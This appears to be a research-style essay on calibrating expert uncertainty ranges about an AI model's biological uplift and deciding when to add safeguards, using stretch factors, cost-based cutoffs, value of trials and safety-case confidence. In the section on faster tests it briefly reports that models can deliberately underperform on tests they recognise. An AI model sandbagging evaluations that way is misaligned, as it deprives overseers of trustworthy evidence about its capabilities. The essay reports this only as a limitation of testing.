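Nine out of ten results on the same side of the center seems a sensible minimum for shifting a range. If results are equally likely to fall on either side, nine or more out of ten will land on the same side about 2% of the time, and eight or more about 11% of the time. The ten invented questions in the table, with six results below the center and four above, give no reason to shift. Neither does the wider record on AI, where forecasters have guessed too low on tests and too high on practical help.

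A shift calculated from the same ten questions as the stretch factor will fit those questions slightly too well, so the conformal guarantee no longer strictly holds. Calculating the shift from older questions and the factor from newer ones avoids this problem, but it requires a longer record than most developers will have.

Using separate factors for high and low misses helps when the misses on one side are larger. Shlyakhter got a better fit by analyzing high and low errors separately. A developer worried about a threshold also cares mainly about results that come in high. In the invented record, the largest upward miss was 2.6 half-widths. Using only that miss, the developer can set an upper limit of about 8.8 on the panel's ratio with 90% confidence. The two-sided method gave an upper limit of 31, entirely because one result came in too low.

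The two upper ends don't mean quite the same thing, though, because an upper limit with 90% confidence allows a 10% chance of a higher result rather than 5%. Lowering that chance to 5% by ranking one-sided errors takes at least 19 questions.

### Corrections that are already in the range

Before stretching anything, the developer has to find out what has already happened to the range.

Say an evaluator answers in the four-question format of Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, giving a range of 1.7 to 3.5 with a best guess of 2.5 and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 1.3 to 4. This conversion differs from stretching because it assumes the evaluator's 60% is accurate, whereas a stretch factor replaces the stated confidence with how often such ranges have actually contained the true value.

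The linear conversion makes ranges too narrow even for a perfectly calibrated evaluator. On a bell curve, turning a 60% range into a 90% range requires multiplying its width by 1.95. The linear conversion multiplies it by only 1.5, which gives a hit rate of 79%. In the original study, the format produced 80% ranges with a hit rate of 68.1%, according to Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*. The Australian defense experts did far worse with their rescaled 90% ranges. A rescaled range therefore still needs stretching, by a factor based on the hit rate of rescaled ranges.

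Combining experts is different because averaging their distributions actually widens the range. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* found that every combination method it tested reduced miscalibration to some degree. In the Australian study, Hemming and colleagues raised the hit rate from 36% to 93% just by averaging the distributions. The combined ranges typically covered 63% of the span of all the experts' answers, so also stretching them by the bell-curve factor of 3.5 would have made them more than twice as wide as that span.

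Experts A and B, who gave 1.2 to 2 and 4 to 8 for the uplift ratio, show how much the order of the steps matters. All of these results use the bell-curve factor of 2.44:

| Procedure | Range |
|---|---|
| Average the distributions, no stretching | 1.3 to 7.4 |
| Stretch each expert's range, then average | 1.0 to 11 |
| Average, then stretch by the same factor | 0.4 to 26 |

The last procedure is best avoided, because a factor based on individual experts' hit rates doesn't apply to a combined range. It is safest to combine the experts' answers to the seed questions in the same way as their answers to the real one, then calculate a hit rate and a factor for the combination. If the hit rate is 85%, as it was for typical groups in the Great Barrier Reef study, a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 is enough. If the analyst averaged end points instead, the range has widened very little and may need almost the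 full factor for an individual.

Ranges made with Haran's SPIES format had hit rates of 74% and 77% in two of the experiments, so they would need to be stretched by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7, not 3 or more.

Pessimistic assumptions inside an estimate are harder to spot. In a calculation of cancer risk from benzene in soil, Shlyakhter combined high values for the concentration, the amount of soil a child swallows and the chemical's potency with a low body weight. The result was close to the upper limit from widening the uncertainties with u at 1. The match was a coincidence, but it shows that several cautious inputs can together act as a hidden stretch factor. An evaluator who assumed unusually capable novices and generous deadlines at every step may have built one in too, so the developer should ask about such assumptions.

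Disagreement between experts can also show that their ranges are too narrow, even when nobody knows the right answer. If two experts' ranges are far apart, at least one of them is wrong. Particle physicists handle this by multiplying all the reported errors by the same factor, chosen to make the errors about large enough to explain the disagreement. *Errors on Errors* (Cowan, 2025), a lecture on uncertain error bars, mentions this practice. For experts A and B, the factor is about 5, which is a rough figure because it comes from only two opinions. Agreement doesn't show that ranges are wide enough, because experts may share a mistake. A developer that averages the experts' distributions shouldn't also apply this factor, since the average already includes the disagreement.

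### A default for evaluators with no record

Most developers will start with no record at all. For a 90% range that an evaluator gave by naming both ends at once, or that a panel simply agreed on, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Move to a log scale for a ratio, or a log-odds scale for a success rate.
2. Assume a hit rate of 40% and Laplace tails, which gives a stretch factor of 4.5.
3. Stretch both sides by that factor and leave the center where it is.
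4. Trim any values that the unaided success rate rules out.

The panel's 1.5 to 4 becomes about 0.3 to 22. Many people will find that range too wide to be useful, as students do when Yaniv and Foster show them how much wider their own ranges would have to be, but asking for a narrower one doesn't add any knowledge. A developer that wants a tighter range can get several independent evaluators, use a better question format or start collecting seed answers. After nine or ten seed answers, it can begin to replace the default factor with its own.

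Only step 2 requires judgment. Without a measured hit rate for uplift, the developer has to decide which earlier forecasters its evaluators resemble. If they are like the population and energy forecasters, the factor is about 3.8 and the upper end is about 16. If they are like auditors with training and a chance to revise, their ranges may need hardly any stretching. If they are like people answering trivia questions, even a factor of 4.5 is too small. Shlyakhter faced the same choice and could only recommend picking the past data that most closely resemble the case at hand. The developer should make and record that choice before it sees the panel's range, because afterward it will know which factor lets it release the model.

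## Judging a stretched range against a threshold

The default procedure widened the panel's range from 1.5–4 to roughly 0.3–22, which contains the developer's threshold of 5. Almost any wide range would contain it, so the developer can't decide what to do from that alone. A more useful figure is the chance that the ratio is above 5, which the developer can weigh against the consequences of being wrong.

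### The chance of crossing

The middle of the panel's range on a log scale is 2.45. In natural logarithms, the threshold of 5 is 0.714 above that middle, and the range extends 0.490 to each side. If the panel's uncertainty follows a bell curve on this scale (a lognormal distribution), 0.490 is 1.645 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.298. The threshold is then 2.39 standard deviations above the middle, and the chance that the ratio is above 5 is 0.8%.

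Stretching the range by a factor of 2.44, the bell-curve factor for a hit rate of 50%, raises the standard deviation to 0.727. The threshold is then 0.98 standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing it is 16%. With a factor of 3.5, the chance is 25%.

The upper end of a stretched range depends enormously on the assumed shape of the errors. At a hit rate of 40%, it was 11, 22 or 174. The chance of crossing 5 hardly depends on the shape at all:

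| Assumed hit rate | Bell curve | Laplace | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (face value) | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| 40% | 22% | 24% | 24% |
| 36% | 25% | 26% | 26% |

If the hit rate is 40% and misses split evenly above and below the range, the chance of a ratio above 4, the top of the range, is 30% whatever the shape of the distribution. The shape matters little at 5, which isn't much further out, but it matters more for a distant threshold. At a hit rate of 50%, the chance of a ratio above 20 is 0.2% under a bell curve, 2.6% under a Laplace curve and 7.3% under a Cauchy curve.

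### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the chance that the model is past the threshold, C the cost of needless safeguards and L the loss from missing a crossing. If the developer adds safeguards, they turn out to be needless with probability 1 − *p*, for an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C. If it doesn't, its expected loss is *p*L. It should add safeguards when *p*L is greater than (1 − *p*)C, which is the same as

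*p* > C / (C + L).

If L is nine times C, the cutoff is 10%. The panel's original range implies a chance of 0.8%, so the developer would release the model with ordinary safeguards. Stretching the range by a factor of 2.44 raises the chance to 16%, so the developer would add stronger safeguards. Adding them would have an expected loss of 0.84C, compared with 1.47C for going without.

Other fields use the same rule. Pauker and Kassirer developed a version for doctors, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues describe in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). Under this rule, a doctor should treat a patient with an uncertain diagnosis when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. B corresponds to L and H to C. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support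 in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for approving a production process.

Some versions of the formula look different because they define the costs differently. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares the probability with C/L, where C is the cost of a review, whether or not it is needed, and L is the whole loss that the review prevents. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million whether or not they are needed, and would prevent a loss of $100 million. That formula gives 10/100, or 10%. In the developer's formula, L is the net loss, which is $100 million minus the $10 million cost of safeguards, or $90 million. The result is 10/(10 + 90), which is also 10%.

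Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. A developer could make a related mistake by setting L to the damage from an attack when *p* is only the chance of crossing the threshold. If a crossing would lead to a $50 billion attack one time in a hundred, L is $500 million. If C is $50 million, the cutoff is about 9%. Using the full $50 billion would lower it to 0.1%.

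C can be substantial. Safeguards in biology also block legitimate researchers, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. C also differs between thresholds. Anthropic found that it could maintain its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, but warned that those for higher levels might be impossible without help from others. The loss from a missed crossing is probably greater at those levels too, so the cutoff could move either way.

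C and L fall mostly on different people. In its guide to accepting or rejecting products, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which writes international guidance on measurement, calls the chance of wrongly accepting a product the consumer's risk and the chance of wrongly rejecting one the producer's risk (JCGM, 2012). A developer pays for much of C, while the public would suffer most of L. If the developer counts only its own losses, it will set the cutoff too high, so there is good reason for someone else to set the ratio, or at least review it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one such arrangement, in which regulators set limits beforehand and compare developers' risk estimates with them.

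### What simpler rules assume about the costs

Every simple rule for when to act has a cutoff, and that cutoff implies a ratio of L to C even if the developer never discusses them. For example, a developer that acts when the upper end of a 90% range crosses the threshold is acting on a 5% chance that the true value is above it, which is right if L is 19 times C.

| The developer adds safeguards if | Cutoff | L ÷ C | Original range | Stretched by 2.44 |
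|---|---|---|---|---|
| the lower end is above 5 | 95% | 0.05 | No | No |
| the central estimate is above 5 | 50% | 1 | No | No |
| the chance of crossing is above 10% | 10% | 9 | No | Yes |
| the upper end is above 5 | 5% | 19 | No | Yes |
| it can't put the chance below 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 999 | Yes | Yes |

JCGM recommends matching the rule to the consequences of a mistake. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, using a radar with a 2% uncertainty, should write a ticket only when the radar reads 107 km/h or more. This is similar to requiring the lower end of the range to be above 5, and it makes sense when wrongly punishing someone is the worse mistake. For a dangerous capability, the worse mistake is usually failing to notice that it has crossed the threshold, so the allowance should be below the limit.

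"Cannot rule out" is the most protective rule in the table only because its cutoff is 1 in 1,000. With a cutoff of 10%, it would be the same as the cost-based rule.

Developers and evaluators still report many of these judgments in words. In September, METR (2026) was uncertain about Claude Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. A reader could take "unlikely" to mean 5% or 25%, and if L is nine times C, those figures lead to opposite decisions.

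### When the threshold is vague

All of these rules treat the threshold as exact. JCGM does the same, though it acknowledges that limits in food safety and environmental protection may be uncertain because the effects of a wrong decision are hard to assess.

Suppose the developer chose 5 as its best guess at the level where serious harm becomes much more likely, but is only 90% sure that this danger level is between 2.5 and 10. That range has a standard deviation of 0.421 on the log scale. If errors about the model and errors about the danger level are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation with the panel's original range is √(0.298² + 0.421²), or 0.516. The chance that the model is past the danger level is 8% with the original range, 20% after stretching it by 2.44 and 26% after stretching it by 3.5.

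Uncertainty about the danger level therefore matters most when people think they know the model well. It raises the first figure tenfold and the last by barely a percentage point. The range for the danger level is probably too narrow as well, but any factor for stretching it would be a guess.

Undefined words, such as the "meaningful uplift" that Jackson and colleagues criticize, are a different problem, because no experiment could settle what they mean. The people responsible for the decision can each name the ratio they take the words to mean, and the developer can check whether the differences would change the decision. With a 10% cutoff, a threshold of 3 calls for safeguards whether or not the developer stretches the panel's range by 2.44, because the chance of exceeding it is 39% with stretching and 25% without. A threshold of 8 doesn't call for safeguards in either case, since even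 the stretched range gives only a 5% chance. Stretching changes the decision only for thresholds in between, such as 5.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion of uplift poorly defined and recommends several precise measurements at key steps in a laboratory protocol. A developer could set thresholds for the most important of these steps, but would then need a range for each.

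If harm rises steadily with uplift, a ratio of 4.9 is hardly safer than one of 5.1, so the developer may do better to estimate the average harm over the whole distribution than to use a sharp line. Widening a range can raise that estimate. Stretching on a log scale leaves the panel's median at 2.45 but raises the average ratio from 2.6 to 3.2 with a factor of 2.44, and to 4.2 with a factor of 3.5, because the high values move further than the low ones.

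Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, found the same effect in ratings of safety-critical computer systems. A level 2 system fails between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. Suppose an assessor's most likely value is 3 in 1,000, near the middle of that band on a log scale. If the assessor is less than about 67% confident that the system is at least level 2, the average failure rate falls in the worse band, level 1. The paper also reports the judgments of 12 experts on a real case. Apart from three doubters, the group was about 90% confident in level 2 or better, but its average failure rate was 1 in 100, the boundary between the two levels. Assessors often respond to such doubts by lowering a system's rating one level, which is a crude way of stretching.

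### When another trial is worth its cost

The developer could also wait for more evidence. Suppose the threshold applies to the true ratio rather than the result of one trial, and the panel's range estimates that ratio. With the range stretched by 2.44, the best decision is to add safeguards, at an expected cost of 0.84C. Perfect information would remove that cost, so no trial can be worth more than 0.84C.

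A real trial is worth less than perfect information. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a guide to funding business experiments with AI, treats the value of perfect information as only an upper bound and considers what a specific design could teach. A trial with 100 novices in each group, where 4% succeed unaided, would give a result with a standard error of roughly 0.58 on the log scale. The developer would combine that result with the stretched range and apply the 10% cutoff again. On average over the possible results, the developer would add needless safeguards 26% of the time and miss a crossing 1.4% of the time. The expected cost would fall to 0.39C, so the trial would be worth about 0.45C.

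With the panel's original range, the same trial would be worth about a thousandth of C, because hardly any result could change the decision. Overconfident experts therefore make the model look safe and also make the test that could correct them look like a waste of money.

The longer a trial takes, the less it is worth. Suppose the trial takes four months, the developer uses the stronger safeguards in the meantime, and C and L build up evenly over the model's time in service. If the model is in service for a year, the result can help for only eight months, and the trial is worth 0.30C, or $6 million if C is $20 million. If a successor replaces the model after six months, the trial is worth 0.15C, or $3 million. Anthropic ran into this problem with a laboratory trial it supported. The results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A slow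 trial may still be worthwhile because its result becomes a seed answer for the panel, which improves later decisions about other models.

Faster tests help only if a dangerous model would probably fail them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, one with no dangerous help, should change an estimate of a model's danger. Suppose a model past the threshold gives dangerous help on 1 in 1,000 test prompts, and a model below it does so half as often. A clean result on 520 prompts is then 0.77 times as likely from the first model as from the second. That would lower the developer's 16% chance that its model is past the threshold only to about 13%, and it would take roughly 1,100 clean prompts to get below 10%. If both rates were ten times as high, 520 clean prompts would lower the chance to 1.4%.

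A skilled red team can provide much stronger evidence. If it would succeed 90% of the time against a model past the threshold and 10% of the time against one below it, a single failed attempt lowers the chance that the model is past the threshold from 16% to about 2%. But the 90% and 10% figures may come from overconfident experts. Kaur also notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognize.

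### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case for a model ends in a claim such as "deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, want developers to attach a probability to that claim. On this view, a safety case needs a hit rate. They give the example of a forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in twenty, so listeners can be 95% confident in the next one.

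One fragment of a case about hacking has seven parts that must all be true. Being 95% confident in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. The panel's original range gives 99.2% confidence that the uplift ratio is below 5, just short of that requirement. Stretching the range by a factor of 2.44 lowers that confidence to 84%, so the whole argument can't reach 95% however strong its other parts are.

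The method they used multiplies together the confidence in each part or adds up the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented it, no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both give very low figures and largely ignore how the parts support one another (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). In their new method, different kinds of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence in it. A developer could therefore support "the ratio is below 5" with both the panel's judgment and a trial, provided the two don't share errors.

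Bloomfield and colleagues also calculated how much a small doubt can matter. If an expert is 95% sure that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 in 1,000 but can't describe the remaining 5%, the worst case is a yearly chance of about 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the doubt, so making the estimate ten times lower would barely reduce it, while halving the doubt would almost halve it.

### Objections to stretching as a policy

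If a developer stretches every range, every model may seem to be past its threshold, in which case the ranges won't help it decide which models need stronger safeguards. With a factor of 3.5 and the rule about upper ends, a panel that gave a range of the same relative width around 0.9 would trigger stronger safeguards, even though it thought the model slightly unhelpful. The cost-based rule is somewhat more selective, since its 10% cutoff would allow a central estimate of up to 1.3 with that factor and 2.0 with a factor of 2.44. The developer can also match its response to the chance of crossing, using cheap safeguards at 5% and expensive ones only at 30%. Even so, at a 16% chance, about five out of six models that get stronger safeguards won't need them, which is acceptable only if L really is much larger than C. If nearly every range still leads to the same decision, the panel's opinion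 carries too little information, and the money would be better spent on testing.

Evaluators who know that the developer will stretch their ranges may narrow them first. If the panel believed the range was 1.5 to 4 and expected a factor of 2.44, it could report 2 to 3, which the developer would stretch back to 1.5 to 4. If evaluators do this on every question, their measured hit rate falls and the next factor rises to compensate. This correction fails if they answer seed questions honestly and narrow only the range that affects a release. Mixing the two kinds of question makes such selective narrowing harder, as does paying evaluators for the accuracy of their ranges before stretching.

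Multiplying a guess by 2.44 can also give a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that numbers can mislead, citing the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on quantitative risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. Words can mislead too, as when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. The developer can avoid much of the false precision by finding the hit rate (how often the panel's ranges contain the truth) at which its decision changes. With a 10% cutoff, it would need safeguards if the panel's hit rate is below about 62% under a bell curve, or 67% under a Laplace curve. The developer then only has to defend the judgment that the hit rate is below about three-fifths, rather than the exact figure of 2.44. Most of the groups that psychologists have studied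 fall below that rate.

The most troubling possibility is that a developer will pick whatever numbers allow a release. Even if it kept the stretch factor at 2.44, it could claim that L is only four times C, which raises the cutoff to 20%, or move the threshold from 5 to 7, which lowers the chance of crossing to 7%. Anthropic, for example, revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, three months after adopting a new version of its policy. Such changes can be improvements, but outsiders can judge them more easily if the developer makes them before it sees the next panel's range.

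Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Such a developer can still decide in advance on the stretch factor, the cost ratio and the rule for acting. For each model, it can record the panel's original range, the stretched range, the chance that the model has passed the threshold and the decision, and add the trial result when it arrives. If twenty-five models each have a 16% chance, about four should turn out to have passed the threshold. If ten have, the factor was too small or the ranges needed to move up, and the developer can use the recorded misses to help work out which.
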